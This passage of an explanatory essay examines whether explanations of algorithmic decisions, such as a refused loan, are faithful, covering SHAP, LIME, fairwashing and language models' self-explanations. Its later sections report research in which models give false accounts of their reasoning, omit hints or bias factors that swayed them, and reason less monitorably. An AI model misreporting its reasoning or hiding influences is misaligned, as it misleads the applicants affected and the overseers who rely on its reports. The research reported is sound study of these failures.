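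Many of their results concern decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can use for one person.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP shares | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Slopes | Any smooth function | The slopes are limited and can't change too fast |
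| A counterfactual that need not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |
| The nearest counterfactual | None of these kinds of model | The lender guarantees that it is the nearest |

Suppose the lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of €65,000. If the model could be a tree of any depth, it might approve her at €65,000 and refuse her at €66,000. If the lender also guarantees that this is the smallest change that would work, she learns that every smaller change would fail. But Günther and colleagues point out that the search programs used in practice don't provide this guarantee.

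Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. Even in an additive model, SHAP shares remain uninformative if the curve for each feature can jump any number of times, which strengthens Koike's case for restricting additive models to smooth curves.

This standard is strict because it counts only what Ana can rule out with certainty. She may reasonably think that few lenders would approve someone at €65,000 and refuse her at €66,000, but Günther and colleagues leave such judgements of probability to future research. The lender could easily remove the doubt by telling her something about the whole model, such as that a higher income never lowers anyone's score.

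### Correlated features

People with high incomes tend to have a low ratio of debt to income, so a lender's model can often predict repayment about equally well by relying mainly on either feature. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stay the same when the lender retrains it, and put every pair of features in order. Retraining from a different random starting point may produce a model that relies on the two features in the opposite order. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it is wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it.

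In a credit example from Caraker and colleagues, a lender retrains its model 20 times on the same data. SHAP ranks income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models, which gives a stable ranking in which some features tie.

The average suits Ana less well than it would suit an economist who wants to know what predicts repayment, because the lender used one particular model to refuse her, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". If that model relied on her income, the lender should tell her so, even if next month's model will rely on her debts. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP calculates the values correctly for each model. Their theorem also concerns how important features are across all applicants, which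 can differ from how important they are for Ana. The theorem gives her a reason to complain that her result may depend partly on a random starting point, but that is a fault of the model rather than of the explanation.

#### The cost of exact answers

The lender may be unable to calculate SHAP shares exactly. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a measure of how reliable an explanation is, and proves that calculating this measure exactly for Shapley values is #P-hard, as is calculating the values themselves. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logic puzzle, and no known method is always fast.

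According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), the difficulty of computing SHAP values depends on the kind of model, the version of SHAP and the assumptions about how features vary together. Some combinations are easy, but others are hard even for decision trees. The results of Günther and colleagues assume the shares are computed exactly, so a faster computer would not make uninformative explanations informative.

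### Six methods, one decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Their models used data on 4,937 defendants assessed by COMPAS and 1,000 German loan applicants, as well as news articles and photographs.

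For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which has 20 features. For the news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in fewer than a tenth of the top 11 positions. For photographs, LIME's and SHAP's ratings of whole image patches had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But the correlation was only 0.001 for two of the slope-based methods, which rated single pixels.

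Some of this disagreement comes from the difference between slopes and shares, which Ana's formula illustrates. On the COMPAS data, two methods that report slopes consistently agreed with each other. Two others, which multiply slopes by the person's values or by her distance from a baseline, also agreed with each other, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each in the second. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, which fits this pattern.

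People who use these methods often don't know what to do when the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreement in their work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

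*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement doesn't make an explanation a good guide. In the three-lender example, every complete method gives the same share of −28 for lenders A and B, yet Ana still can't tell whether a raise would help her.

### Scrambling the model

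An explanation that depends on what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the highlights before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so the networks could memorise the wrong labels but only guess about new images.

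Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their highlights hardly changed even when the researchers had randomised every layer, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Plain slopes and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result: in one test, its highlights still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the signs of the pixels' shares no longer matched the originals. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the picture as an explanation.

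*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. If an image contains only a bird, a good explanation and an edge detector may both outline it, so a method that fails the original test may still work on other images.

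The same problem can occur with tabular data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, SHAP explanations of a model that identified breast cancer with 96% accuracy are hard to tell apart from explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

#### Tests of newer methods

An employer that uses a language model to read CVs might hope to explain the model's decisions with sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the features were used to edit a model's behaviour. The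 researchers conclude that the usual scores can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

Other researchers have randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common scores don't always distinguish a trained language model from a random one. *SAEBench* (2025) is more encouraging, because autoencoders did much better with a trained model than with a random one on most measures that use labelled examples. But a random model contains less for an autoencoder to find, so this result doesn't counter the findings of Korznikov and colleagues, who made the autoencoder partly random.

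*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 autoencoder features and checked the results by changing the features inside the language model. The importance SHAP assigned to a feature had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the effect of changing it, so SHAP gave a rough idea of which features mattered. It did not reliably show whether they pushed the result up or down. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about the same weakness.

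The test results also depend on researchers' choices. A common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's result changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods in this test depends strongly on what replaces the removed values. Ana's score rises by 10 points if researchers replace her three years of credit history with the average for all applicants, but it doesn't change if they use the average for applicants who barely passed, which is also three years. An explanation that names her credit history would pass the first version of this test and fail the second.

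### Explanations that hide something

LIME and SHAP run the model on invented applicants, some of them unrealistic, and a dishonest lender can exploit this. The lender can build a model that refuses people from a certain ethnic group when an application looks realistic, and considers only income when it doesn't. The model therefore judges real applicants by ethnicity, but the explanations depend largely on how it treats unrealistic applications, so they name income. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* reports that researchers have used this weakness to attack explanation methods, and Krishna and colleagues cite work showing that LIME and SHAP are both vulnerable. Making a discriminatory model look innocent in this way is known as fairwashing.

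*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* distinguishes cooperative situations, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A refused loan is adversarial because the lender can expect Ana to use the explanation against it. The lender therefore has a reason to choose an explanation she can't contest, and it may not need to cheat to do so.

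Experiments in the same paper show how much choice the lender has. In the German loan data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common black-box model. A lender can also choose between models that are about equally accurate. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. For a typical applicant in the loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

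The paper concludes that a complicated black-box model has no unique true reason for its decision. Each of the 100 counterfactuals may still be true, but the lender decides which one the applicant sees. Regulators could limit this freedom by prescribing the method and the baseline. Their choice would be partly arbitrary, and lenders could still choose the model, but they couldn't change the baseline to suit each applicant. Lenders could at least disclose their choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies methods by such choices, including the baseline and what it means for a feature to be present, and offers a checklist for reporting them.

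### Who can check an explanation

Ana can test one kind of explanation herself. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she can have the entry corrected and apply again. This tests the explanation only if the lender hasn't changed its model. She can't check her SHAP shares or a claim about how the model treats people like her, because she sees only her own result.

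Refused applicants could pool their letters to check the explanations in them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters they would need if the explanations came from methods such as LIME, which describe how a model behaves for people similar to the applicant. Checking such a description requires letters from other people who count as similar. If these people make up a fraction λ of all applicants, the number of letters needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

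This fraction can be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example with d features in which any reasonably accurate description of this kind covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of people. That limit is one person in nine with three features. With 20 features, as in the German loan data, it is about one in 1.2 billion, so the group would need more letters than any lender has applicants.

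Real data may be less difficult than this example. The analysis also doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't refer to a definite set of similar people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think outsiders can check some explanations when there are few features. But they conclude that when a complex model has many features, people who see only decisions and explanations can't tell whether the explanations are made up. They think the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model.

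#### What a regulator could do

A regulator that can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered application, and SHAP shares by repeating the calculation with the lender's baseline. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that such a regulator no longer needs the explanations. It could, for example, choose a set of applicants and test directly whether the model approves men and women at different rates.

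This is good advice for finding discrimination. Caraker and colleagues give another reason to follow it by proving that auditors can't reliably use SHAP to detect whether a model discriminates through correlated features. But an audit of the whole model can't replace an explanation of Ana's own refusal. The regulator's access helps her by letting somebody verify that explanation.

Explanations may also save auditors some work. In experiments for *XAudit* (2022), they substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor had to make to the model, although the worst cases were much less favourable. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so a regulator that suspects the lender of lying can't rely on this saving.

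A regulator with full access can rule out tampering with the explanation program by reading the code, but this takes a lot of staff and time. Even then, the regulator can't prove that one reasonable baseline is the correct one. It must also make sure that the model it examines is the one the lender used for Ana.

*ExpProof* (2025) offers a cryptographic way to check that an explanation was computed from a lender's model, without revealing the model. The lender first commits to a model, so that it can't secretly replace it later. It then sends each explanation with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing the secret information in it. The paper shows that this is feasible for LIME explanations of neural networks and of random forests, which combine many decision trees. The proof would stop a lender from inventing an explanation, but it wouldn't show that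 LIME was a suitable method or that the lender hadn't designed its model to mislead LIME.

### Faithful but useless, unfaithful but useful

Comparing an explanation with the model can't show whether the explanation is useful. Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because her score was too low. This is perfectly faithful to the model, but she could have guessed it from the refusal. Günther and colleagues give a similar example, an explanation that only repeats the model's result.

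Suppose a post hoc method wrongly reports that Ana's income took 20 points off her score and the missed payment took off 5. The explanation is unfaithful, because income actually took off 6 points and the missed payment 12. Ana would still look for the mistake, because the explanation mentions a missed payment and she has never missed one. If her file were correct, the same explanation could lead her to spend years trying to earn more when waiting for a longer credit history would have been easier.

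Günther and colleagues accept that even uninformative explanations can give engineers useful hints about faults in a model. An engineer can follow up a hint by running the model again. Ana can't run the model, but she can check her own credit file.

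## When a language model explains its own decision

Ana's lender could replace its formula with a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write text one word at a time. The model would read her application, bank statements and covering letter, and decide. If it refused her, the lender wouldn't need SHAP or LIME to explain why, because an employee could ask the model for its reasons and get a clear paragraph within seconds.

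That would spare Ana an explanation that only an engineer can read. But the paragraph is more output from the same black box, so somebody still has to check whether it is faithful. Hima Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, tells AI2050's *Community Perspective* that language models are "deceptively explainable". Doctors found models' explanations convincing because they listed the features the doctors would have used themselves. Yet changing some of those features didn't change the models' output.

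### Reasons before and after the answer

The lender can have the model write out its reasoning and then decide, or decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Only reasoning written first, known as a chain of thought, can contribute to the decision, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it produces each new word. But the model also takes in Ana's application, and anything in it can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

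A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from the calculation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers think the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add separately. A model that decides on loans could similarly have learned to explain its decisions by imitating what loan officers usually write.

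Reasoning written before an answer can also misreport how the model reached it. The same researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine. Its written steps put the value at about 0.8, but the trace showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When nobody suggested an answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. For the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation it described, but a reader couldn't tell from the style of the three answers which one to believe.

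*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by deleting one sentence at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time, while some models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps more. The low figure doesn't prove that the steps were false, since a model may make the same point in two sentences, but a reader can't assume that the answer depended on any particular step.

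### Planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought leaves something out, researchers add a hint to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the version used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then tell it that a Stanford professor favours a different option and ask the question again. If the model switches to the professor's option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

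Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the example questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out a hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation given to an applicant may still be incomplete.

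Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced the answer. These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement. The gap may have other causes, because final answers are shorter than the notes and a keyword search doesn't distinguish between relying on a hint and merely repeating it. Whatever the cause, the gap is a problem for Ana, because a lender would normally send her only the final answer.

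*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider a question, and the arguments it then writes down might lead it to the new answer. This is a fair defence, but it would not satisfy an applicant who was refused a loan she would have got under another name, even if every sentence in her explanation had contributed to the decision.

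### Loans, jobs and diagnoses

Decisions about people usually leave more room for judgement than exam questions, which have correct answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced seven models' loan, hiring and university admission decisions but went unmentioned in the models' reasoning. Their program proposes a factor that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ only in that factor, and compares the decisions. It reports the factor if changing it shifts the decisions by more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

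Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and cited a ratio of debt to income that was too high. It approved the other and cited good creditworthiness as outweighing the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

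The loan test found these unmentioned factors:

| Factor | Models affected | Who gained | Difference in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 | Women | 1.5–2.8 points |
| English proficiency | 3 | Proficient speakers | 2.1–4.8 points |
| Tone of the application | 2 | People who wrote formally | 3.3–4.4 points |
| Ethnicity | 2 | Minorities | 2.0–6.0 points |
| Religion | 1 | Members of minority religions | 3.7 points |

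The program seems to detect hidden preferences well. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the program found 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all those that the model stated openly. But it relies on another language model to write the paired applications, which may differ in more than the intended factor, and the loan applications were synthetic. Shifts of a few points are also compatible with the financial details deciding most cases, so the reasons a model gives may often be true but incomplete.

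Tests on hiring disagree about which candidates language models favour. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that they favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones, whereas *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences by race or gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that models explaining their decisions on CVs with matched qualifications used slightly more words for warmth about women and slightly more for assertiveness about men. A rejected candidate who saw only her own letter couldn't detect any of these patterns.

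Some justifications are too general to explain a particular decision. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of people with different identities, and found the same written justification alongside scores from 0.5 to 1.0, so that justification can't explain why a person received one score rather than another.

#### The evidence in favour

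Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models descriptions of people from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, breast cancer and employee turnover. Each model made a prediction and explained it. Other models then guessed what the first model would predict for a similar person, with and without reading its explanation.

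The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

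However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

These results can be reconciled with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can describe the main criteria well enough to predict most decisions and still omit a factor that changes a few in every hundred. Mayne and colleagues found that in their income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more likely when sex, race or age did. They think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated information and are not hiding prejudice. Ana needs an explanation that is right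 about her own case, even if an engineer could be satisfied with one that is right about most cases.

The newest models may be harder to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that the model can complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. The paper recommends that developers publish five measures, including faithfulness, and finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each leave some out. A lender that buys the latest model therefore can't assume that the percentages for older models still apply.

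### Reading the network itself

Researchers can also study the activity inside the network instead of the text it produces. Lindsey and colleagues build a substitute for part of the model from patterns that represent recognisable concepts, and trace which patterns activate which others. They then suppress some of these patterns in the original model to see whether its answer changes as they predicted from the trace.

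Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain under her right ribs, a headache and high blood pressure. When they asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. A trace of the model's computation showed that her pregnancy and blood pressure had activated patterns for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although nobody had used the word. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

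This is much better evidence than the model's own statement, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the result. But they had chosen an especially clear example. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) may help explain why models describe themselves so unevenly. The researchers found a small set of internal patterns, holding a few dozen concepts at a time, that the model can put into words if asked. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted them, the model could no longer solve problems that take several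 steps, but it answered multiple-choice questions and judged the sentiment of texts about as well as before. If sorting loan applications is more like judging sentiment than like solving those problems, the model may be unable to report much of what decides them.

#### Single neurons

A network's basic units, called neurons, each produce a number that later parts of the network use. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative responses count separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the number depends on what counts as one job. The estimate challenges researchers' long-held view that neurons are a poor guide to how a network works because a single one often responds to several unrelated things.

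*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly stand for related concepts.

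Being able to read each neuron doesn't make the whole decision readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Ana would face the same difficulty with a formula of a million clearly labeled terms.

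A model's decision may also be impossible to summarize briefly. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* also examined the internal workings of models as they made hiring decisions, and found that many attributes contributed, each differing only slightly between acceptances and rejections. An American lender that listed four principal reasons for a decision like this would leave out most of what produced it.

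Another program can translate a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe an internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from that description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a description that contains more information about the state. Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so this method also needs independent checks, such as the tests with random weights that some other methods failed.

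Nobody is yet building these tools for people like Ana. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding models towards detecting and investigating dangerous behaviour. A lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity anyway, so it would have to ask the developer for the explanation. OQ was in a similar position when her bank couldn't say how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

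For now, the lender would do better to change Ana's application and run the model again. But this takes more care than it would with a formula. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and that removing a comma can change a prediction. The lender would therefore need to run each version of the application many times. Suppose the model refuses Ana in 90 runs out of 100 with the missed payment and in 20 out of 100 without it. She would learn that the missed payment greatly raised her chance of refusal, and that the same application would have got her the loan one time in ten.

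### Whether good reasons would be enough

Babic and colleagues think people are owed a justification, which doesn't have to describe what happened inside the computer. On this view, the lender could ask a language model to make the best case for refusing Ana, have an employee check it, and send it to her.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to assess, which works well if a person makes the decision. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. A loan officer could weigh the arguments on both sides and tell Ana which ones persuaded him. His explanation could be faithful to his decision regardless of how the model had arrived at the arguments.

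If the model decides and the officer only signs the letter, a good justification proves much less. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same debt ratio to justify refusing one applicant and approving another, and either explanation could pass as reasonable. An officer who read only the refusal would have had no reason to object. He could learn more by asking the model to argue for granting the loan, because if that argument is just as good, the letter hasn't justified the refusal.

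If a debt ratio of 40% is a good reason to refuse one applicant, the lender needs a relevant difference to justify approving another with the same ratio. It can look for such differences in its past decisions, but it is then checking whether the stated reason matches how it really decides. So even someone who cares only about good reasons needs explanations to be faithful to the pattern of decisions, though perhaps not to every step of the computation. The law in both Europe and America goes further and requires the lender to give the real reasons for the individual decision.

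False explanations are also more dangerous when they are well written. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and they insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. An applicant who might have asked for more detail after a vague letter may accept a sensible, fluent one and give up a complaint that she would have won.

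The decision-maker may welcome such a letter too. *Escaping the “Interpreter's Trap”* argues that judges can defend following a risk score by pointing to it, but have to justify departing from it. A simple explanation, such as "prior arrests", makes the score even easier to go along with, and language models could supply more convincing explanations. The article recommends interpretable models and a real power to contest their results.

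Ana's lender could follow this advice and still use a language model to write its letters. The lender would keep the formula, calculate the SHAP shares of the three features, and have the language model put them into plain words. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a fixed format and a verification step for this use, because models sometimes omit or invent causes. There are only three numbers to verify, so an ordinary program could compare the letter with the calculation before the lender sent it.

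## Experiments on whether explanations help people

A letter that correctly reports Ana's three SHAP shares may still not help her understand the decision. Researchers can only learn whether explanations help by testing them on people, and they have tested two very different groups. One is decision subjects like Ana, who have to decide whether to accept a result, contest it or change something in their lives. The other is professionals such as loan officers and doctors, who have to decide whether to follow a system's advice. The right to explanation is meant to serve decision subjects, but the largest collections of experiments concern people who work with a system's advice.

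### More trust and better-placed trust

Kim and Routledge want explanations to help people trust companies that deserve it and withdraw trust from those that don't. Asking people how much they trust a system can't show whether this happens. If a lender refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them by mistake, and then asks whether they accept the decision, the number who say yes doesn't show how many of them were refused by mistake.

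| Letter | Rightly refused applicants who accept | Wrongly refused applicants who accept |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Soothing explanation | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| Informative explanation | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 |

The soothing letter raises the number of people who accept the decision from 50 to 75, but it is just as likely to persuade people who received a wrong decision as people who received a correct one. The informative letter persuades only 64 people, but whether they accept the decision depends much more on whether it was correct. An experiment can detect this difference only if some of its decisions are wrong.

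Explanations don't always raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people reported more trust in an optimisation program when it came with an explanation, whether in rules, pictures or sentences. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise reported trust in any condition. They lowered it for a program that was right 97% of the time. They made no difference for one that was right 3% of the time, which people distrusted whatever explanation they saw, probably because its mistakes were obvious. Ana sees only one decision, so she has no record of mistakes to judge by.

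People can misjudge a system's performance even when they have a record of it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people who had seen how well an image classifier performed still underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of computer-written answers and did not always trust the better one.

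Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, tested plain explanations on representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person judged six systems, in areas such as finance, health and employment. Adding an explanation to the description made people slightly more willing to let the system decide. Most of this increase came from warmer attitudes towards the systems, and less of it from changed beliefs about them. This fits poorly with Kim and Routledge's view that reasonable trust follows the evidence. If the explanations had worked as evidence, we would expect changed beliefs to account for most of the increase.

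### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same approach with software. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed some details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was.

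On nearly every question about trust, the median answer was higher in both groups that saw explanations than in the group that saw none. The empty explanations did about as well as the real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

The groups are too small to prove much. If explanations had no effect, a split as uneven as zero and four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The participants also all had a background in IT. Eiband and colleagues call the result a tendency. They recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, because comparing real explanations with none can't show whether the content mattered.

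In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got a different result with bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't describe what the AI did. People had to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. One possible reason is that a bogus explanation, unlike "necessary for the algorithm", makes a claim that people can disagree with.

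### What makes a refusal seem fair

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested empty reasons on a much larger scale. They had 4,250 people in Germany read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's programme. The participants then saw the authority's decision and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. Some learned that an official had decided and others that a computer had. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, these were:

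| Reason | What the letter told the mother | Gain in fairness, computer | Gain in fairness, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Rule only | Places depend on capacity, so that children get care close to home when they need it | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Rule and counterfactual | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 1.10 | 0.74 |
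| Rule and cause | The centres she chose have no free places | 1.22 | 0.82 |

The gains are averages over all three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reason. For automated decisions, an empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of a causal one, so it helps, but people notice when a letter deals with the actual case. The main exception was university admission by an official, where an empty reason did as well as an individual one. Individual reasons also reduced the advantage of officials over computers from about 0.5 to about 0.2 points.

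This is strong evidence about how the public sees refusals, but weaker evidence about whether explanations help the people refused. The participants rated somebody else's refusal, and none had reason to think a letter was false. The same sentence would presumably have received the same rating even if the daycare centres had had free places, so a dishonest authority could gain as much from such letters as an honest one.

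People's reactions to their own results can also depend more on the result than on the procedure. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told some of 329 people that a lecturer had allocated their university course topics and the rest that an AI had, although the procedure was identical. Their view of the allocation depended on whether they liked the topic they got, not on who had supposedly decided. So Ana, who got nothing, may find even an excellent letter unfair.

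### From understanding to contesting

Vredenburgh's argument requires that Ana understand the refusal letter well enough to plan or to challenge a mistake, and that her challenge then succeed. It is not enough for the refusal to seem fair.

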